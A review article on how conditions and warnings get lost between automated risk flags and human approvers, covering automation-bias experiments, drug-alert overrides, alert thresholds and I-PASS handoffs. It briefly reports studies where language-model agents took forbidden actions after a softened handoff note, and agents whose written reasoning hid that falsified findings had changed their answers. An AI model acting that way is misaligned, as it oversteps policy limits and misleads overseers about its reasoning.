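# Handoff failures between automated risk flags and human approval decisions

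## How a flag becomes an approval, and where information is lost

Many organisations split a risky decision between two parties. A reviewer, who may be a person or a piece of software, examines a case and passes on a judgement. An approver then decides whether the action goes ahead. For example, a hospital's pharmacy system warns about a prescription and a doctor confirms it anyway, or a scanner flags a code change and an engineer merges it. A handoff is the passing of a case, along with whatever is known about it, from one party to the next.

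In an invented case, a company wants to send a dataset of customer purchases to a university. A scanning program finds a column of customer IDs and raises a flag, which marks the case as one that may carry a risk and needs a decision. A privacy analyst opens the file and judges it "fine to share if customer IDs are removed first". The tracking system has two buttons, "fine" and "not fine", and she presses "fine". The head of data opens the request, sees "fine" and signs. An engineer sends the file with the IDs still in it.

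The analyst's judgement was correct, but it was conditional, meaning that it held only if something else was true or got done. A case like this passes through six steps. Software or a person detects a possible problem, a reviewer judges it, someone records the judgement, a screen or form shows the record to the approver, the approver decides, and someone carries out the decision. Here the condition was lost at the recording step, so the head of data approved something the analyst had never cleared.

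### Five ways to lose a condition

The simplest loss occurs with the two buttons, where nobody records the condition because the form has no place for it. A free-text box helps only if the writer uses it well. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents (language models that write and edit software) taking over one another's interrupted work. It found short notes that kept the general account but left out the exact warning that mattered for the next edit.

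Even if the tracking system has a comment box and the analyst types her condition into it, the approval page may display only the status. An auditor who later searches the database will find the condition and may wrongly conclude that the head of data knew about it.

A third possibility is that the page shows the condition in small type under a green "fine", and the head of data signs without reading it. Opening the page is only weak evidence that someone read the condition. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) ran experiments with a simulated life-support system and an automated diagnostic aid. They suggest that some participants who followed wrong advice had looked at the contradicting information without taking it in, which they call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

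Or the head of data reads the condition but doesn't act on it, because he assumes that the engineer will strip the IDs, while the engineer takes the signature as a sign that somebody already has. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using language models in every role. One model reviewed a made-up office request and correctly found something that blocked it, such as a missing approval. A generated note then passed the finding to another model, which had to choose an action without seeing the full policy record. In the paper's illustration, the note mentions the missing security approval but calls it a formality, and the last model acknowledges the gap but still asks to send the file.

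When the note carried the blocker forward unaltered, the last model never chose a forbidden action. When the note deferred the question of who should settle the matter, the model chose one in 60.8% of runs. Sun and colleagues also tested repairs to damaged notes. Without repair, 81.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Restoring the unmet requirement lowered that only to 73.4%, while adding an explicit stop label lowered it to zero. These results partly reflect the experiment's design, since the last model worked under a policy that treated caveats as non-blocking. An approver who has learned to skim past comments may well behave the same way, but the experiment did not test people.

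The condition can also reach everyone intact and then go out of date. The engineer removes the IDs and the head of data checks and signs, but then the research team refreshes the export from the live database, which restores the ID column. Or the team adds postcodes and birth dates, which the analyst never saw. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) built a system that merges machine logs with workers' handover reports. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* lists the mix of stale and current facts in event records among the problems the system has to solve.

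An auditor can tell these losses apart by checking whether the stored record holds the condition, whether the approver's screen displayed it, whether the approver can say what it was, what anyone did about it, and whether the file that went out is the one the analyst examined. Different losses need different fixes. For example, a mandatory condition field fixes the two-button problem but doesn't help when an approver skims.

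### Terms for errors and error rates

Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests to share data in a year, and 20 of them would expose personal details. The scanner flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless requests, 65 in all.

| Term | Meaning | In the data office |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, and to check less because it is there | The head of data stops opening files that the scanner has passed |
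| Commission error | Following an automated recommendation that is wrong | The scanner recommends "share", the IDs are in plain view, and he shares the file |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it | The scanner overlooks a column of phone numbers and so does he |
| Over-reliance | Accepting a system's output when it is wrong | He accepts a mistaken clearance |
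| Under-reliance | Rejecting a system's output when it is right | Annoyed by earlier mistakes, he dismisses a correct warning |
| Alert fatigue | Declining attention to flags after many that needed no action | By the fortieth harmless flag he clears them unread |
| Recall | The share of truly bad cases that a check catches | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
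| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are truly bad | 16 of 65, or about 25% |

Even with a false positive rate of 5%, three flags in four are false because harmless requests are so much more common than dangerous ones. Alert fatigue grows under these conditions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on how people use automation and lists false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse, the older word for under-reliance. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) likewise note that false alarms from alerting systems have harmed the working relationship between people and machines more than missed alerts have.

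Omission errors are hard to judge because they can follow from sensible reasoning. The scanner passed 935 requests, of which 4 were dangerous, so the absence of a flag lowers the risk on a given request from 2% to about 0.4%. It is reasonable for a head of data to spend less time on unflagged requests, though he will be wrong four times a year. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue more generally that apparent complacency in people who use alerting tools may often come from making decisions under uncertainty.

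### The cockpit studies

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation psychology. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which three quarters of pilots using an automated checklist followed its prompt to shut down an engine that was not on fire. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In 1996, Mosier and the social psychologist Linda Skitka used the name "automation bias" for decisions that rely on automatic advice instead of a full examination of the evidence.

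These results left open whether the pilots were simply inattentive, since people also miss things without a computer's help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick answered this question in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving the same task to people with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. The map and gauges produced 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six it gave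 an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who obeyed a false instruction could have detected the error by checking those instruments.

Students without the aid missed 3% of the six silent events, and students with it missed 41%. On the six false instructions the aided group obeyed 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. (The NASA report's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on the silent events, but its own average, 2.44 misses out of six, works out at 59%.)

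Aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. By the report's averages, aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true of the silent events but not of the whole session. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how serious the missed events are, and the experiment counted them all equally.

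The aided students put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith in the machine does not explain the result very well. Those who made more errors were more likely to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. Skitka gave Aviation Today a similar explanation in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), saying that people choose whatever takes the least effort and work less hard when they share a job, even with a computer.

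Pilots in a simulator did no better than the students, who may be a poor guide to professionals because their task was dull and nothing was at stake. The same article describes a trial in which an alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, yet they later wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Many later experiments have repeated the basic finding in other trades, though the rates vary widely.

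Unlike the students, an approver in an office usually has no gauges known to be right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error counts as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available to the person who made it. On that view, the head of data who saw only "fine" was not biased, and training him to be more vigilant would not help unless it sent him back to the file. They also separate weak automation bias, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The weak kind fits an approver who never read a condition, and the strong kind fits one who read it and overrode it because the system reported "fine". The strong kind fits less well if he only assumed that a colleague would deal with the IDs.

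### When the first reviewer is a machine

The students could not ask the aid what it meant. An approver who gets a case from a colleague can ask, and this is probably the largest difference between a handoff from a person and one from a machine. If the analyst writes "remove the IDs", the head of data can call her and find out whether she meant the loyalty-card numbers as well. Bishop and colleagues draw here on the theory of common ground, which describes conversation as a joint effort to work out what both sides already know and what one of them still has to explain. They note that machine logs are precise but contain only what someone set them up to record, whereas a person's report includes intentions and plans but is subject to lapses of memory. Hospitals, where a bad handoff can mean a missed treatment, use both written forms and conversation for this reason.

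Unlike a scanner, a language model can answer questions, but its account of its own reasoning may be incomplete. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave such agents false results from their own tools and reports that the agents' written reasoning did not disclose that they had changed their answer. Commercial products mostly pass more text to the human. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at customer-service tools from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that hand a conversation to a human with its history or a summary, and found no sign that any of them tests whether the human has understood it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes rules for more interaction. A software agent can ask a person a question with fixed answer options, and whoever takes over a shift must accept a handoff that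 lists open blockers. However, the agent's question can carry a default that applies if nobody replies in time, and if that default is badly chosen, an unread question would count as approval.

Accountability also shifts when a scanner replaces a human analyst. Two people handling a case can both be called to explain themselves, and the analyst has her own reasons to make sure the condition gets through. A scanner has no such reasons and cannot be held accountable, so responsibility falls on the approver and whoever chose the scanner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed legal and technical design for controlling AI agents, would record each approval against a named person, so that someone can be held responsible for approving a case without thinking. The paper concedes that the design cannot govern how well that person thinks about the case. Research on pilots gives some reason to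 doubt that naming approvers would make them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

Software can also hand over far more cases than a colleague, who is limited by the effort of writing each one up. If the scanner's 65 flags arrived in one batch and the head of data had an hour for them, he would have about 55 seconds for each, hardly enough to open the file. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how high volume reduces scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. It proposes narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver when there are too many escalations. Jovchevski and colleagues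 would not count errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias. On that view, if the head of data made errors in this example, the review should examine the time he was given and who decided it was enough.

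## Choosing which cases to flag for a person

In the data office, 20 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, but dangerous cases are often much rarer. Suppose the company grows until it receives 10,000 requests a year, still with 20 dangerous ones, and buys a better scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The scanner flags 18 of the 20 dangerous requests and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Of the 517 flags that reach the head of data, 18 are real, a precision of 3.5%. At three minutes a flag, he needs nearly 26 hours to review them all, and he spends about 25 of those hours on harmless requests.

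### What a lower threshold costs

Detectors of this kind usually give every case a score and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false flags. The table compares four thresholds for the same scanner, assuming that the scores of harmless and dangerous requests follow two bell curves of equal width. This is a common simplification, and real scores may not fit it.

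| Recall | False positive rate | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17% | 10 | 17 | 37% | 1.4 hours |
| 75% | 1.2% | 15 | 120 | 11% | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% | 26 hours |
| 95% | 10% | 19 | 998 | 1.9% | 51 hours |

As the threshold falls, each additional dangerous request caught brings more false flags. Raising recall from 50% to 75% catches five more dangerous requests, with about 21 false flags for each. Going from 75% to 90% catches three more, with about 126 for each, and going from 90% to 95% catches one more, with 499. The last step would still be worthwhile if a leaked dataset did more damage than 25 hours of extra reviewing, provided the head of data recognises the dangerous request when he sees it.

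The reviewer may not recognise every dangerous request he sees, and more flags could make him worse at it. With recall at 75%, he sees 15 dangerous requests, and if he recognises 90% of them, he stops 13 or 14. With recall at 90%, he sees 18, but if the extra false flags mean he now recognises fewer than 75% of them, more dangerous files get out than before, even though the company has paid for 19 more hours of reviewing.

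Precision also depends on how common dangerous cases are among those the detector scans. If one request in five were dangerous, the same scanner would have a precision of 82%. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis of software that detects bleeding in brain scans, estimates that 40–50% of alerts are false among unselected emergency patients. Precision is much higher in high-risk groups such as trauma patients, over a third of whom have a bleed. An organisation can therefore cut false flags by scanning only the riskier cases, but it will miss any dangerous ones among the rest. It can also put a second automated filter between the detector and the person.

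### The prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, see-through objects on a noisy background, an artificial version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to answer that nothing was there when tools were rare. Psychologists call the higher miss rate for rare targets the prevalence effect.

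Critics objected that many of these misses might be slips of the hand. After answering "no" a hundred times in a row, people might press "no" again even though they had seen the tool. In some experiments, people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. If slips explained all the misses, adding an undo button would solve the problem.

They are a less likely explanation for radiologists, who file a report on each case. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw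 were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The comparison is imperfect because the readers in the session knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues point out that these differences should, if anything, have made them less careful. A better test would require either adding many cancer cases to a real clinic's workload, which the staff would notice at once, or having radiologists read thousands of healthy scans in a laboratory.

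False alarms moved in the opposite direction, rising from 20% in normal work to 27% in the session, though that difference could be chance. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which prevalence did not change how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones overall. These findings suggest that people who rarely see a bad case demand stronger evidence before they report one. A manager who sets a detector loosely to avoid missing bad cases makes them rarer among the cases flagged, and may therefore make the reviewer stricter.

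Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also report the effect in airport screeners, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners checked several sets of bags with few banned objects, then one set with many, then another with few. They did better on the set with many, and the improvement carried over to the last set.

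One kind of target can be rare even when targets as a whole are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, a head of data who has cleared hundreds of flags about phone numbers could easily miss the only one about medical codes.

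Not every experiment finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more of the rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy and there were few errors throughout. The cause is also unsettled. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. All of these studies used pictures, so we can only guess how large the effect is for someone reading written requests.

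*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe and his co-workers tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was an occasional burst of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. Since paired searching failed, adding a second approver may not fix a weak approval step. Bursts of known cases also let an organisation measure how many bad cases its reviewers catch.

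### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if a combination could be harmful. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. Hospitals log these decisions, so drug alerts are probably the best-measured risk flags.

Doctors override most medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates for drug-interaction alerts between 56.3% and 95.6%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90%. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged for problems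 of every kind at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in 2024. The hospital issued 67% of them, but doctors had first revised nearly a fifth of those issued.

A high override rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If the head of data handled all 517 of his flags correctly, he would stop 18 requests and override the other 499, a rate of 96.5%. If he cleared every flag unread, the rate would be 100%. An auditor could hardly tell these cases apart by the override rate alone, and would need to check how he handled the 18 requests that should have been stopped.

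Researchers have therefore examined overridden alerts to judge whether the doctor was right. In the 2020 review, the share of overrides of interaction alerts that experts judged appropriate ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another. Experts within a study mostly agreed, so the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and standards of judgement.

Several large studies support the doctors. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions at a teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2%. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Prescribing two kinds of blood thinner together produced half of all the alerts. The researchers blame false alarms on software that looked back over too long a period and ignored patient details such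 as heart readings. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it did not matter for that patient.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still intend to follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examines a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). In these cases the doctor goes ahead on the understanding that somebody will do a blood test or lower a dose, and an override rate cannot show whether anybody did.

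Doctors also override some alerts they should heed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (2013) sampled 496 overrides in primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate. The remaining 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the share of inappropriate overrides may be higher than average. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), an override became more likely with each additional alert. Habit may explain this, but many of the repeated alerts concerned refills of a painkiller that the patient already tolerated, and overriding those was often sensible.

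### Fewer alerts, and alerts ranked by severity

If people click through flags because so many are false, removing the false ones should make them pay more attention to the rest. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. Among orders that produced only one alert, where it was clear which alert the doctor was responding to, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

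The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled but remained very low. The number of accepted alerts fell from 398 to 175, so doctors cancelled fewer orders in response to these alerts than before. The researchers did not measure harm, so the effect on patients is unknown. They also could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and doctors may have been accepting severe ones at 3.9% all along. The reduction in interaction alerts did not raise acceptance of other warnings, which stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

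The screen design may be one reason. Bayview's software showed different types of alert in the same window, font and colour, so a severe alert looked just like the thousands of weaker ones that had come before it. The doctor also had to click "Details" to learn which drugs were involved.

In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared records from two hospitals with the same kind of interaction checking. Only one hospital ranked its alerts by severity, making severe alerts look and behave differently. Clinicians accepted the most severe alerts 100% of the time with ranking and 34% without it, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

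The gap is large, but the study compared two hospitals with different staff and did not assign the ranking at random. The rate would also be exactly 100% if the top rank gave clinicians no way to continue, in which case it is weak evidence about their attention. Labels alone may achieve much less. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno's result with a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than weaker ones.

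The Shanghai hospital also ranks its alerts. A reminder requires no response from the doctor, a warning requires the doctor to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and a mandatory alert requires a revision. Tang and colleagues report that reminders stopped 0.99% of prescriptions, warnings 54.2% and mandatory alerts 96.91%. The alerts also differ in seriousness, so the whole increase from 1% to 54% can't be attributed to the effort of writing a reason. But only 517 of the 52,146 reminders stopped a prescription, and a hospital could reasonably ask whether the other 51,629 were worth the interruption.

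Those percentages depend on the software's rules. In April 2024 pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and monthly flags about its dose rose from between two and four to 3,022 in May. Doctors withdrew most of the flagged prescriptions, and the hospital's overall stopping rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. Tang and colleagues count a prescription as irrational when it breaks one of the software's rules, so their figures measure how often doctors yielded to the software, not how often it was right.

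### Flags that inform and flags that block

In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and his co-workers ran a randomised trial at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia to test a near-complete block on prescribing two drugs together. The drugs were warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, clinicians in one group had to call the pharmacy to continue with the order, while the others got the usual pop-up, which they could easily dismiss.

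The block worked as the researchers intended. Clinicians gave up the order for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 blocking alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 ordinary ones (13.5%). However, four patients in the blocked group got a drug they needed late. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

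If blocked clinicians had abandoned orders at the ordinary rate, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111, so the block stopped roughly 85 additional orders and caused four known delays. The benefit might have far outweighed the harm, or the reverse. The trial measured whether clinicians dropped the order, and it almost certainly had too few alerts to show how many bleeds the block prevented.

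Some hospitals make alerts harder to override without forbidding it. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. The pharmacist first explained the reasons against the drug combination. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. Because they knew about the danger, this is further evidence that a high override rate need not come from inattention, though it doesn't show that the doctors were right.

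Whether a flag should inform or block depends on its precision and the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the precision of the flag, i the share of correct flags that approvers would ignore if allowed to, H the harm when a bad case goes ahead, and D the harm from holding up a harmless one. A flag that only informs leads to an average harm of p × i × H, and a flag that blocks leads to an average harm of (1 − p) × D. Blocking therefore does less harm when H/D is greater than (1 − p)/(p × i).

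If the head of data would ignore 30% of real flags, a leak must be more than about 92 times as harmful as a needless delay to justify blocking at the scanner's 3.5% precision. At the strictest threshold in the table, where precision is 37%, a leak needs to be only about six times as harmful. The scanner could therefore block the few requests with the highest scores and only inform the head of data about the rest. The formula assumes that a block stops every bad case and that nobody finds a way round it, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of blocking.

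A block also needs someone available to lift it. When pharmacists in Shanghai were online, the software sent them any prescription a doctor had defended against a warning, and issued it automatically if they did not answer within 30 seconds. Of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists, 295 timed out, and the hospital issued 221 of those. Pharmacists rejected another 220, but doctors could overrule them by giving a reason, and 58 were issued that way. Tang and colleagues count all 1,384 as pharmacist-reviewed, including the 295 that no pharmacist answered in time.

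## Writing a conditional judgement for the next reviewer

Doctors who override a drug alert because they plan to monitor the patient have made a conditional judgement. If the blood test is due after their shift ends, it will happen only if the next doctor knows about it. Researchers have studied hospital shift handoffs by interviewing both sides, recording the conversations and counting the errors that followed, so these handoffs are probably the best baseline for how much information is lost when one person briefs another.

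### What interns thought they had conveyed

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied the daily handoff between junior doctors on a children's ward in Chicago. At 11:30 each morning, the intern finishing a 30-hour shift briefed the intern taking over. They had a dedicated room, a written summary of the patients and senior doctors supervising. Right afterwards, the researchers asked the outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would list as the most important information about each patient. At one o'clock, they asked the incoming intern to list it. Both interns could look at the written summary during their interviews. The analysis covers 19 pairs of interviews and 72 patients.

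Outgoing interns expected 2.6 items per patient to get through, but incoming interns listed only 1.6. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not list first the item that the outgoing intern expected to come first, and for 40% the incoming intern didn't mention it at all. The paper's abstract describes the 60% as information that was not successfully communicated, which is too strong. The incoming interns may have taken in some of the missing items but thought them minor. Still, neither side noticed a problem. Incoming interns rated how well the handoff had prepared them at 8.8 out of 10 on average, and outgoing interns had guessed 8.0.

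Chang and colleagues explain this with research on the psychology of communication. Because speakers know what they mean, they assume their words are clear and don't check that the listener has understood. Arora, in *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, adds that senders tend to assume receivers have the same information they do, and more so the better the two know each other. Practice didn't help the interns, who communicated no better later in the year. An analyst who has worked with the head of data for a decade may be especially likely to write "remove the IDs" without mentioning that she also means loyalty-card numbers.

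Incoming interns reported 69% of "if this, then that" items and 65% of tasks, but only 38% of plain facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that instructions matter more to someone about to start a shift. This is a reason for the data office to write "delete the customer ID column before sending" instead of "the file contains customer IDs".

The 69% may be too high, however. One outgoing intern expected the incoming intern to know that the patient should start feeding again after surgery and that, if this went well, the intravenous fluids should stop. The incoming intern reported only that the patient was coming back from surgery and should start feeding. The researchers apparently counted this as a match, although it omitted the conditional instruction to stop the fluids.

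Reasons got lost too. When the outgoing intern had given a reason for an item, the incoming intern failed to mention it 60% of the time. In one case, both interns knew that somebody had to follow up with the case manager, but they understood the purpose differently, which would lead to different phone calls. One thought it was to make sure she had spoken to the patient's own doctor, and the other thought it was to check that nothing was delaying the patient's discharge.

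Leaving out an exception to a default is particularly dangerous. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* (Williams, Sebok-Syer and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2014 survey of trainee doctors at Stanford's hospital, in which only two thirds said that handoffs consistently mentioned when a patient was not to receive full resuscitation. A doctor who hears nothing about resuscitation will normally attempt it, much as an engineer who hears nothing about a condition will send the file.

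### The five parts of I-PASS

The paediatrician Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed I-PASS, a standard handoff format, to prevent omissions like these. The name stands for its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver.

The outgoing doctor starts with illness severity, calling the patient "stable", "unstable" or a "watcher" (someone who might get worse), so that a colleague covering dozens of patients knows whom to look at first. The labels need clear definitions to be useful, but *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* notes that no field of medicine has formally defined them. Doctors in the surgical department it describes labelled just 1.6% of patients as watchers, probably too few.

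The patient summary covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, how the doctors now assess the case and what they plan to do. The action list gives the tasks for the next shift, each with a time and an owner.

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on with the patient, and contingency planning means saying what might happen and what to do about it. For example, a doctor might write "if her temperature goes above 39, take a blood culture and call the senior doctor". This is a conditional judgement because it implies that the current treatment is fine as long as her temperature doesn't go above 39.

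The analyst's "fine to share if customer IDs are removed first" has the same logical form, but forgetting the condition has a different effect. If the night doctor forgets the instruction about the fever, most nights nothing goes wrong because the patient never develops one. The customer IDs are already in the file, so if everyone forgets the condition, the IDs will leak. A condition that must hold before an action therefore needs more protection than a contingency plan.

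A usable contingency also needs a measurable trigger. *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery* recommends stating the readings that call for treatment, the treatment to give and the patient's condition at the time of the handoff. If a nurse calls at night about a drooping face, the doctor on duty can use the recorded condition to tell whether the droop is new.

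The last part, synthesis by the receiver, is a read-back. The incoming doctor repeats the main points, asks questions and restates the tasks, and the outgoing doctor corrects any mistakes. This directly addresses the problem in the Chicago study, because the sender can check what the receiver heard instead of guessing. A read-back can't recover a condition the sender never mentioned, and a receiver who repeats the sender's exact words may still not understand them.

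Doctors seldom do all this without training. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) examined a simulated Friday evening at a Geneva hospital. Thirty doctors received a handoff of four patients, started a night shift, took calls about two more patients and then handed all six to a colleague. Only two had ever been trained in handoffs. Three senior doctors had agreed beforehand on what each handoff should contain.

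On average, the participants passed on 51.9% of the expected information, and only 37.2% of what they passed on was on the experts' list. Supervisors did no better than residents. When receiving the initial handoff, every participant asked questions, but only one summarised anything back, for one patient. The scores depend on three experts' judgement, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have chosen a different list.

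Contingency plans were missing from 54% of the handoffs. This figure overstates the problem, because the experts had included no contingencies for three of the study's eight cases. But in another case, where the experts did expect one, only 27% of the handoffs had any.

### Whether I-PASS reduces harm

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) provides the main evidence for I-PASS. Starmer and her co-workers introduced the program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Research nurses searched for errors in 10,740 admissions over six months before the change and six months after it, at the same time of year. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

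Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, errors that harm a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests the patients had not simply become healthier.

The study compared error rates before and after the intervention without a control group, so other improvements over the same period might explain part of the fall. The nurses who collected the reports also knew which period they were in. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. By the paper's figures, the two hospitals with the highest starting rates, 54 and 56 errors per 100 admissions, account for about two thirds of the overall fall. Unusually high rates often fall somewhat on a second measurement even without an intervention.

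I-PASS was also introduced as a bundle. Besides the handoff format, the hospitals gave residents a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer course. They trained senior doctors to observe handoffs and give feedback, and promoted the program with posters and a logo. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts mattered most, so the effect of the format alone is unknown.

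*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an Atlanta hospital that came close to trying the format alone. The hospital added an I-PASS form to its electronic records and replaced conversation with chat messages, without the rest of the bundle. Staff used the form 45% of the time and stopped when the pilot ended. In interviews, day doctors complained about the time it took and suspected that the night staff weren't reading it. One found that the night staff did not carry out recommendations left in the form. Several preferred chat because they could get confirmation from the other doctor. The pilot did not measure errors, so it does not rule out that a form people actually used would help.

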